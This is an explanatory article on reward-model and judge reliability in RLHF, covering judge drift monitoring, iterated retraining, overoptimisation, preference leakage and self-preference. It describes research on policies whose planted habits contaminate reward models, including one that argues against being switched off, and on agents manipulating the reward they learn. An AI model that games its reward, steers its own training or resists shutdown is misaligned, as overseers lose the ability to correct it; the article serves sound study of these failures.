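Developers have long subtracted reference scores for reasons unrelated to version changes. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes earlier RLHF work in which the baseline was the score of a fixed reference response, either a human-written answer or a sample from the initial model. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) proposes a method that samples several baseline responses to each prompt from the supervised model before reinforcement learning begins.

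To compare versions, the team scores the same reference responses with both and subtracts each version's reference score from its other scores. In the earlier two-prompt example, B and D could serve as references, and A and C would then score 1 under both versions.

Subtracting an average score for each prompt can make the selected data less helpful when a team selects across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted the average score of 12 reference responses to each prompt and selected again. The order within every prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selection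 fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six reward models they tested.

The subtraction moved selections away from prompts with mostly good responses and toward prompts with mostly poor ones. The constants in the raw scores evidently carried some information about quality, although training on comparisons doesn't require them to. Three of the six models were trained only on comparisons, and one of those lost the most. The choice of references also affected the results, so a team using this method should freeze the reference responses along with the rest of the anchor set.

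Another option is to tie the score level to human ratings during training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models to match the average human rating of each prompt's responses as well as the differences between those responses. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models chose responses rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by models trained only on the differences, although their accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). Training every version to match the same ratings should also make their scores easier to compare, but the experiment didn't test successive versions.

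Score cut-offs need checking on new data even when the reward model stays the same. A raw-score cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the data kept 26% to 35% in the other half. For five of the six models, it kept 46% to 60% of the responses in a related dataset. Keeping a fixed share of responses instead of using a fixed score avoids this problem.

### Monitoring for changes over time

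A one-off audit works when the team knows the version has changed. But the provider of a hosted judge can change it without notice, and the first sign may be a fall in the average score of a product's responses. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge has changed (version drift) or the product has (distribution shift).

The judge regularly rescores items from an anchor set that people have already labelled. In the main setup there are 200 anchors, and the judge scores a randomly chosen one after every five new items. All scores run from 0 to 1. Li calculates

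g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and compares it with g₀, the average before monitoring began. Since the anchors and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can move the average of g.

The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier anchors only. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the wealth doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, implies that the wealth in a fair game then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. Li runs ten such games in parallel, one in each direction for each of five scoring criteria, and raises an alarm if any reaches 100. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most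 10%, even if the team checks after every anchor and stops whenever it likes.

Suppose the judge used to score anchors 0.05 above the human labels on average, so g₀ is 0.525. After a change it scores them 0.10 below, so g is 0.45. If λ is 1 and the gap is the same for every anchor, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.075, and the wealth passes 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 new items. Real gaps vary, so the wealth rises and falls along the way.

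A similar test checks whether the judge's scores on the product's new responses have fallen. If only this product test raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the drift to the product. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the rule attributes the drift to the judge. This waiting period, which Li calls the guard width, is needed because a stricter judge also lowers scores on the product's responses, and can set off the product alarm before it has rescored enough anchors to set off the anchor alarm.

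Li simulated streams of 1,200 items, using assistant responses from HelpSteer2 and summaries of Reddit posts, and changed the judge or its prompt after the first 300 items. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In another, the judge stayed the same but received a stricter prompt.

| | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
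| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, guard width 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, guard width 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse product attributed to the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False alarms with no drift, Li's anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no drift, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, compares recent anchor gaps with the baseline at the 5% significance level after each new anchor. A single test would give a false alarm 5% of the time, but 1,200 items include 240 anchors, so the test has 240 chances to give one. On the assistant responses, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the change happened. Li also tried a classical change detector calibrated on streams without drift. It kept false alarms to 8% there, but detected only 8% of the version changes.

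The figure of 60 out of 60 slightly overstates the detection rate. Li's comparison with the other detectors gives 97% for the same case, apparently because two alarms came before the change. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution, because the new version in this case was more lenient and the product test detects only falling scores, so the change could hardly have been mistaken for a worse product.

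In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict because the scores can no longer be trusted. A team that gets this verdict needs to check its product again, because the product may also have become worse.

The method also needs plenty of anchors. With 50 anchors, and one rescored every 20 items, it detected the new version in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a separate simulation with an artificially stricter judge, the method with these same settings wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product. Even with 200 anchors, it typically took about 500 items to detect the new version. Li puts the total cost of the main setup at 64% of the cost of having the stronger judge score every item.

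The test tracks the average gap, so it can miss the order change in the five-score example, where the mean stays at 3. It would also miss a collapse of all scores to the old average. A team could apply the same betting method to whether the judge still prefers the human-preferred response in each anchor pair, since the method requires only a bounded quantity with a known starting average. Li also pools all topics, so a change in how the judge scores only code would be harder to detect.

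Human labels aren't needed to detect a change in the judge, because the change would show up in a fixed anchor's score. But subtracting the labels from the scores can reduce noise, and the labels show whether the judge now agrees with people more or less than before. Labels can become outdated if people's standards change, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

A team that runs its own scalar reward model rarely needs a sequential test, because rescoring a few anchors after each software update reveals most changes.

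## Can training on the policy's outputs corrupt a reward model?

Retraining a reward model on the policy's own responses can make it more accurate or teach it to reward something irrelevant, depending mostly on what the good responses have in common. In simulations with an ordinary policy, retraining made the reward model harder to exploit. But when researchers built a policy whose good responses shared an odd habit, the reward model learned to reward that habit, even though the labellers disliked it.

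### Retraining an ordinary policy's scorer

Bai and colleagues collected on-policy comparisons because their reward models had been trained on too few excellent responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether repeating this process eliminates overoptimisation or only delays it. They replaced human labellers with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million.

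They ran four rounds. In each, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold reward labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policy had plenty of room to overoptimise. They compared several ways of carrying work over from one round to the next:

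| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to train on | The newest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best, but all three clearly beat a single round |
| Reward to optimise | The newest reward model; the average or lowest score across all versions; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the average and lowest scores gained most from larger ones |
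| Where the policy restarts | The supervised model; the last round's policy; a blend of old and new weights | The supervised model was the most reliable |

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed over the rounds when comparisons were pooled and the policy restarted from the supervised model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at that divergence and beyond, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

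When the rounds are pooled, the fourth reward model learns from four times as many comparisons as the first, so its advantage could come from the extra data. Training only on the newest round is a better test of on-policy data because each reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons. Those reward models also prevented the steep fall in quality, so the source of the responses matters as well as the number of comparisons. This is cleaner evidence for on-policy data than Bai and colleagues' mixed comparisons.

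A better reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming so alike after long optimisation that PPO has little variation to learn from. Blending old and new weights worked better, but it could not repair the worst runs.

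The models were tiny, and the gold reward used the same standard throughout. The starting policy was also ordinary, and its good answers had not been deliberately given a shared irrelevant feature.

### A policy whose good answers contain a keyword

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately set up a case in which a policy's outputs skew the preference data so that RLHF reinforces unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on accurate, safe answers that used the word "AI" in almost every sentence, and on unhelpful or harmful answers that left the word out.

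The policy learned to write both kinds, mainly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you", which appears in about a fifth of the prompts in Anthropic's public comparisons. It used the keyword in 42% of responses to prompts with the phrase and 12% of responses to prompts without it.

The researchers then ran standard RLHF. The policy generated four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. To check GPT-4.1's rankings, they asked 20 people to pick the best and worst responses to 1,000 prompts.

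| Where the keyword appears | GPT-4.1's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chosen response | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only in the rejected response | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| In both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| In neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of similar responses, one with the keyword and one without, it chose the one without in 79.4% of cases. But in the training data, it chose the responses with the keyword because they were better answers, so a team checking the labels one by one would have found little to correct.

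The resulting reward model nevertheless gave higher scores for the keyword itself. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 1,000 pairs of responses, alike except that one contained the keyword, and the reward model scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of them. PPO against this reward model raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%, while the responses improved according to GPT-4.1's evaluations. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, had the same effect. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised the share from 20% to 60%.

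Hahm and colleagues built policies with nine other habits that weren't tied to a single word, such as promoting Nike, glorifying military strength and arguing against being switched off. Each habit became more common when a reward model trained on that policy's comparisons picked the best of several responses.

### How correct labels teach the wrong lesson

A reward model with a single feature shows how this happens. Suppose it can detect only whether a response contains the keyword, and gives w points if it does and none if it doesn't. When both responses in a pair contain the keyword, or neither does, the margin is zero whatever w is, so the pair has no effect on w. In the remaining pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the keyword response a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−w) of being chosen. The best fit makes this equal to the observed share:

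1 / (1 + e^−w) = 41.21 / (41.21 + 0.12) = 0.997

w = ln(41.21 / 0.12) ≈ 5.8

A margin of 5.8 means a practically certain preference. The human labels give a margin of 3.3. If GPT-4.1 had labelled only matched pairs and chosen the keyword version in 20.6% of them, the best-fit w would have been ln(20.6 / 79.4), or about −1.3. The labeller's preferences are the same in both cases, but w changes sign because the policy supplied different pairs.

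A real reward model can also detect quality. Suppose it gives v points for a good answer and w points for the keyword. If the keyword appears in every good answer and in no bad one, the margin between a good and a bad answer is always w + v, so the comparisons determine only the sum. The values w = 5.8 and v = 0 fit exactly as well as w = 0 and v = 5.8, or w = −1 and v = 6.8. This ambiguity is more harmful than the free constant for each prompt, because a policy can earn the w points by adding the keyword to any answer.

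The actual reward model seems to have learned mostly about quality. In the matched pairs, the keyword added 0.61 points on average. Among the policy's own responses, those with the keyword scored about 8.5 points higher than those without. The two sets of responses came from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the keyword itself accounted for less than a tenth of the gap. But even a small bonus matters in training, because adding a word is much easier than writing a better answer.

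Hahm and colleagues also weakened the link between the keyword and quality, and found that the keyword became more common only when responses containing it were at least slightly better than the others. When they were slightly better, 22.56% of pairs had the keyword only in the chosen response and 0.66% only in the rejected one, which gives w ≈ 3.5. Picking the best of 16 responses then raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the figures were 5.74% and 9.21%, which gives w ≈ −0.5, and the keyword's share didn't rise.

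### The same habit can spread under an uncontaminated reward model

The rise from 0.194 to 1.00 doesn't measure how badly the reward model was contaminated, because the keyword would probably have spread even with an uncontaminated one. Hahm and colleagues tested four published reward models unconnected to the policy. On matched pairs, all four usually scored the version without the keyword higher. But when these models were used to pick the best of the policy's responses, the keyword became more common as the number of candidates grew.

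The scores from Skywork's model show why. In matched pairs, it scored the version with the keyword 4.5 points lower on average. But among the policy's own responses, it scored those with the keyword 31 points higher because they were far better answers, so picking good answers from this policy also meant picking the keyword.

Choosing the best of several responses can quickly increase how often the keyword appears. One version of the policy, which needed no trigger phrase, used the keyword in 45.4% of its responses. If responses with the keyword always scored higher, the best of two responses would contain it 1 − 0.546² = 70% of the time, and the best of four 91%. The measured shares were 65.0% and 81.6%, although in that test the reward model had learned from the policy's comparisons.

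The four published reward models didn't change, so this is not contamination. It isn't overoptimisation either, since quality rises with the score. To fix it, the policy has to learn to write good answers without the keyword, so that a reward model has some to select. Cleaning the reward model's training data can't help when the reward model is already unbiased.

To isolate contamination, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary chat data to get policies without the link between keyword and quality. They confirmed that picking better responses with an independent reward model didn't make the keyword more common. They then trained reward models on the skewed comparisons from the original policy and used PPO to train the new policies against them. At the checkpoint with the best responses, the keyword's share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0%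 for Llama.

This is the best evidence that a reward model can pick up one policy's habit and pass it on to another, though the effect is much smaller than the headline result. If these shares come from the paper's usual set of 500 test prompts, the rise for Llama is 20 responses, some of which could be chance. The control was also a selection test rather than a PPO run against a reward model trained on ordinary data, so PPO itself might have caused part of the rise.

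A small amount of skewed data can be enough. The researchers mixed pairs in which only the chosen response had the keyword into Anthropic's ordinary comparisons. When these pairs made up 5% of the mixture, the keyword spread about as much as with the fully skewed data. This may be because pairs that don't differ in the keyword have no effect on w, as in the one-feature model. Suppose that 1% of ordinary pairs differ in the keyword, half in each direction. In a mixture with 5% skewed pairs, 5.475% of pairs have the keyword only in the chosen response and 0.475% have it only in the rejected one, so w is about 2.4 even though the other 94% of pairs don't differ in the keyword.

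The same arithmetic gives w ≈ 2.0 for a 3% mixture, but the researchers didn't see the effect emerge in that mixture. Some other factor, such as the length of training, must therefore also affect how much skewed data is needed to produce it.

### Five rounds with the skewed policy

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether repeated retraining would correct the problem. In each new round, they took the best policy so far, collected comparisons of its responses to 2,560 new prompts, pooled these with the earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from its initial weights. This combination had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. In Hahm and colleagues' test, the keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth, but by then quality was also improving more slowly.

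The last column of this table gives the one-feature weight implied by the pooled comparisons.

| Round | Keyword only in chosen | Keyword only in rejected | Keyword in both | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 0.12% | 3.12% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 28.52% | 0.08% | 34.38% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 22.48% | 0.06% | 49.69% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 18.32% | 0.06% | 59.41% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 16.88% | 0.04% | 64.52% | 6.0 |

The researchers attribute the late improvement to the shrinking share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the keyword, but the ratio that determines w hardly changed. After the first round, the policy supplying the new responses used the keyword almost every time, so most new pairs had it on both sides and labellers who disliked it could not show that by choosing between them. The new comparisons diluted the misleading ones without contradicting them. Dilution is a weak correction, but it can help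 because training time is limited and less of it goes to the misleading pairs.

On-policy data can correct a reward model's mistake about a behaviour only while the policy's responses still vary in that behaviour. If a policy flatters users in half its responses, labellers can mark the flattery down, but if it flatters them every time, labellers have no response without flattery to prefer.

### A response's effect on the next reward model

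PPO rewards a response for its current score but does not account for how the response will affect the next reward model when it becomes training data. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) worked out what a policy would maximise if training accounted for both. They treat iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first by producing responses and the reward model then fits its parameters to them.

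The reward model's parameters are φ, and φ* is the value of φ that minimises the model's total loss on the policy's responses. A change in the policy affects its expected reward directly, by changing the responses, and indirectly, by changing φ*. The ordinary policy gradient accounts for only the direct effect.

To find the indirect effect, give one response a little extra weight, ε, in the reward model's training data. At φ* the slope of the total loss is zero, and it must be zero again after the parameters adjust. This moves the parameters by about ε · I(x, y), where

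I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on that one response, and H is the curvature of the total loss. The flatter the total loss, the further a single response can move the parameters. Statisticians call I the influence of the response. Let g be the slope of the policy's average score with respect to the parameters. The extra weight then changes the average score by ε times g · I(x, y), so a policy that counted both effects would maximise

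r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Gauthier and colleagues call the second part the steering term. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point. They tested this assumption at 81 checkpoints of a small neural network, and it failed at all of them. However, a simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one at most of the checkpoints.

The simplification treats H as the identity matrix and replaces g with the slope of the response's own score. Suppose also that the reward model learns from numerical ratings, with a squared-error loss of ½(r − U)², where U is the response's true worth. Then ∇ℓ = (r − U)∇r, and the steering term becomes

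−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

This is negative for an overrated response and positive for an underrated one. The researchers multiply it by a chosen strength γ and add it to the score.

Suppose response A scores 8 but is worth 5, and response B scores 7 and is worth 7. Ordinary training favours A. Write k for γ‖∇r‖², evaluated at A. The corrected scores are

A: 8 − 3k

B: 7

B's score stays at 7 because its error is zero. With k = 0.5, A's score falls to 6.5 and training favours B. With k = 0.2, A's score falls only to 7.4, so A stays ahead. The correction reverses the order only if k is more than 1/3. At k = 1, A's corrected score equals its true worth, and a larger k puts the score below that.

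Nobody knows U in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" estimate, which uses score drift between two successive versions of the reward model to infer where the scores are wrong. If the latest update lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high, and the correction lowers it further. For reward models trained on comparisons, the method uses the change in margin instead. In a test with language models, the estimate had the right sign for about 93% of candidate responses.

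### Did the language model collapse?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the steering term causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces them. In their toy experiment, each response is a list of 50 numbers, and its true quality depends on how close it is to a target list in which only the first three numbers are nonzero. The reward model is linear, so it cannot represent quality that peaks at the target. Under standard retraining, the policy drove up numbers that should have been zero, and true quality clearly fell while the score stayed high. With the correction, the policy settled close to the target.

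A second toy experiment used a small neural network as the reward model, and standard retraining again missed the best response. Widening the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem. Keeping the entire training history also helped a lot, but keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results from pooling all the comparisons.

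These failures can occur even if retraining doesn't worsen the reward model's errors. In the paper's informal account, retraining may correct the score of one overrated kind of response, but by then the policy has shifted to another. That would be overoptimisation against a series of reward models, each of which correctly scores the responses that the previous one overrated. Contamination occurs when a reward model is too small to be accurate on all responses, so fitting the latest ones makes it less accurate on others.

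The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ran for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 32 tokens to one prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. They updated only the last layer of the reward model. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct supplied the "true" preferences. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the final policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

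| Comparison with standard retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

Neither result shows that the standard policy collapsed, meaning that its true quality fell during training. The experiment compares only the final policies with one another, so the standard policy may have improved on the starting policy, just by less than the corrected ones did. Showing a collapse would require comparing the final standard policy with the starting policy, or tracking true quality over the 500 steps.

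The 63.22% also has an explanation unrelated to foresight. The stronger correction uses the source of the true preferences when picking a response, which standard training can't do. That source scores a response by the probability the original Llama model assigns to its words. Since the policy started as the same model, the correction tends to keep it close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would.

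The lookahead correction doesn't have this advantage, and its result is much weaker. Its win rate falls to 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, and the p-value accounts for the choice of questions but not for differences between runs. The correction may well be useful, but the evidence that ordinary retraining leads to collapse comes from the toy experiments.

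### When a learner can influence its own goal

The steering term favours honest behaviour only if the labels are accurate. When they are, a response that the current reward model overrates gets a low label, the next reward model scores such responses lower, and a far-sighted policy avoids producing them. If a policy could mislead the labellers, the full steering term would favour responses that got undeservedly high labels, because those labels would raise the policy's future scores.

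*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general case of this incentive, in which an agent learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The main example is a child who can ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1, so the child would earn more reward with the banker's goal.

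| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Nothing; both parents reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | It can change the answer but not the chance of each answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | It decides the answer | Riggable |

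A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation.

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that an agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its goal and be rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that its reward depends on a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Under a riggable process, an agent may even accept less reward under every goal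 it might learn in order to influence which one it learns.

By this definition, training a reward model on the policy's own responses is riggable. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, the labeller stayed the same, but the comparisons implied different things about the keyword depending on which policy had written the responses.

Riggability means that a policy can influence what its reward model learns, but not that training directly rewards it for doing so. PPO freezes the reward model while the policy trains, and no update credits a response for its effect on the next version. This training can still contaminate a reward model by accident, or because someone planted the habit. Adding a steering term would reward the policy for contaminating the reward model wherever the labels are wrong. The lookahead correction favours responses whose scores the latest update raised, whether or not the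 labellers were right about them.

Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of performative stability, in which retraining a reward model on the responses of a policy optimised against it produces the same reward model. They warn that repeated retraining may not converge to this point, because a small change in the reward model can change the policy a lot. Even a stable reward model could be wrong about anything the policy never varies. If every response contains the same keyword, new comparisons will never reveal that labellers would prefer responses without it.

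### How likely is this in ordinary training?

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the keyword and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Their main policy was an extreme case. In pairs where only one response contained the keyword, that response was preferred about 340 times as often as the other, because the responses without the keyword were mostly bad or harmful. The weaker version of the policy still gave a ratio of 34 to 1. Both ratios were probably exaggerated by building each pair from the best and worst of four responses, which turns a modest average advantage into a lopsided set of pairs.

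Weaker links between quality and irrelevant features are easier to imagine. Hahm and colleagues cite work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed a political leaning. Iterated RLHF could also create such links. If labellers compare responses from several snapshots of a policy, the later snapshots will often be better, and they will also show more of the habits that training has introduced. The chosen responses would then contain those habits more often, even though no one planted them. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why the *Mutual-Taught* policy did worse without the older preference data.

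Given the results of Wolf and colleagues, retraining the reward model on fresh responses is still a better default than keeping one that was never trained on them. Their safest recipe restarts the policy from the supervised model each round, which discards the habits that reinforcement learning added. It can't remove a habit that the supervised model already had. In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the skew was in the starting policy, so every restart brought it back.

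## How can contamination reach the labels and the tests?

In the keyword experiments, the labeller judged fairly and the problem came from the policy's responses. The labels can also be contaminated if the model that supplies them is the policy, its predecessor or a model of the same family. And a reward model can look better than it is if its test resembles its training data.

### Labels from other models

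Models supply much of the public preference data. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the 81,973 comparisons behind the first Skywork reward models. People labelled 17% of them and GPT-4 labelled 10%. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labelled the other 73% by scoring five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

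ArmoRM often rated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses above those of 70-billion-parameter ones. The Skywork team considered this a bias and subtracted 0.1 from each of the small model's scores before deciding which comparisons to keep. That changed the mix of comparisons but not which response in each pair counted as better, so any mistakes ArmoRM made within a pair stayed in the data.

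### Preference leakage

Developers often fine-tune a policy on a stronger model's responses, then have the same model or a relative judge the policy. The judge may overrate the policy because the policy has picked up a familiar style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. They describe three ways in which the model that wrote the training data (the teacher) and the judge can be related:

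- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B and a copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs, using the three models that had written the answers as judges.

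For each student, let W₁ be its win rate when its own teacher judges and W₂ its win rate when the other student's teacher judges. With A as the average of the two, the student's excess is

(W₁ − A) / A

and the preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Then A is 50% and the excess is 20%. Gemini's student has the same excess, so the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched like this, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points.

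For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% respectively.

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. The score compares two judges only with each other, so it can't show which one is biased. If GPT-4o split the wins evenly between the two students and Gemini gave its own student 70% of them, the score would still be about 21%. Gemini may have been the only biased judge, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

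Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher is a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers; same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Teacher is a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers; new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (judges: GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
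| Same family, different series (judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

The judge's preferences remained almost intact after an extra generation of training, so a team that trains each policy on its predecessor's responses may keep passing those preferences on. The 2.8% is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weaker judges, and noisier verdicts would also push the score toward zero.

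The leakage fell as Li and colleagues replaced more of the teacher's answers with human-written text or answers from a mixture of models, but they found no share of teacher answers below which it clearly disappeared. It was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics.

The training method made a large difference. In one experiment, the student was first fine-tuned on human-written data and then wrote two responses to each prompt. The teacher picked the better one, and direct preference optimisation trained the student on those choices. The score was only 5.2%. Of the experiments, this one is the closest to having a related model label a reward model's training data, because the teacher supplies choices instead of text to imitate. Even the 5.2% needn't mean the labels were bad, since a policy trained on one labeller's choices should score higher with that labeller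 than with another.

Removing surface features also reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B rewrote the students' responses, keeping the meaning but removing the original style, format or wording. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For the Llama and Gemini pair, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without the style or format, and hardly changed without the wording. In a separate test against human labels, adjusting the judge's scores using held-out examples cut another measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

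The judges seemed unable to recognise their own students' responses, doing about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to. A small classifier trained for the task told the three students' responses apart 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left recognisable traces in the text. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond to those traces differently.

### Do models favour their own text?

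When the policy itself supplies the labels, they may reflect self-preference, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* as a model rating its own text above other text that people consider equally good. They found it in language models that judged news summaries. With simple prompts, all three models they tested could tell their own text from other text more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the strength of the preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition.

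That suggests recognition plays a part, but a strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier work for testing few models, or for drawing judges and competitors from the same pool, so that each judge faced different competitors. They used mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where researchers can check which answers are correct and so count only the cases in which a judge prefers its own worse answer.

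Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this count is too high, because a question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, and it may be guessing when it compares the answers. To estimate how much of the error is guessing, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and kept the better answer. If a judge gives its own bad answer a 40% chance of being the better one and the other model's bad answer 36%, only the extra 4 percentage points count as self-preference.

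Their results for one family of judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions, show how much this can matter. A panel of three other models decided which answers were worse.

| Qwen 2.5 judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
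| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge looks the most biased on the uncorrected measure, but its judgments were close to random. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own outputs. These results cover one model family on one benchmark, so they may not generalise.

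Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments, with 16 models and 9 datasets, and about half the results lost statistical significance. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertain judging. They use that figure for a different quantity in the abstract, so the loss of significance is the safer result to rely on.

The remaining excess doesn't prove that judges recognise their own text. A judge might choose a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake itself, regardless of who wrote the answer. The result is similar for a team using the policy as a labeller, because the labels still reward the policy's existing mistakes.

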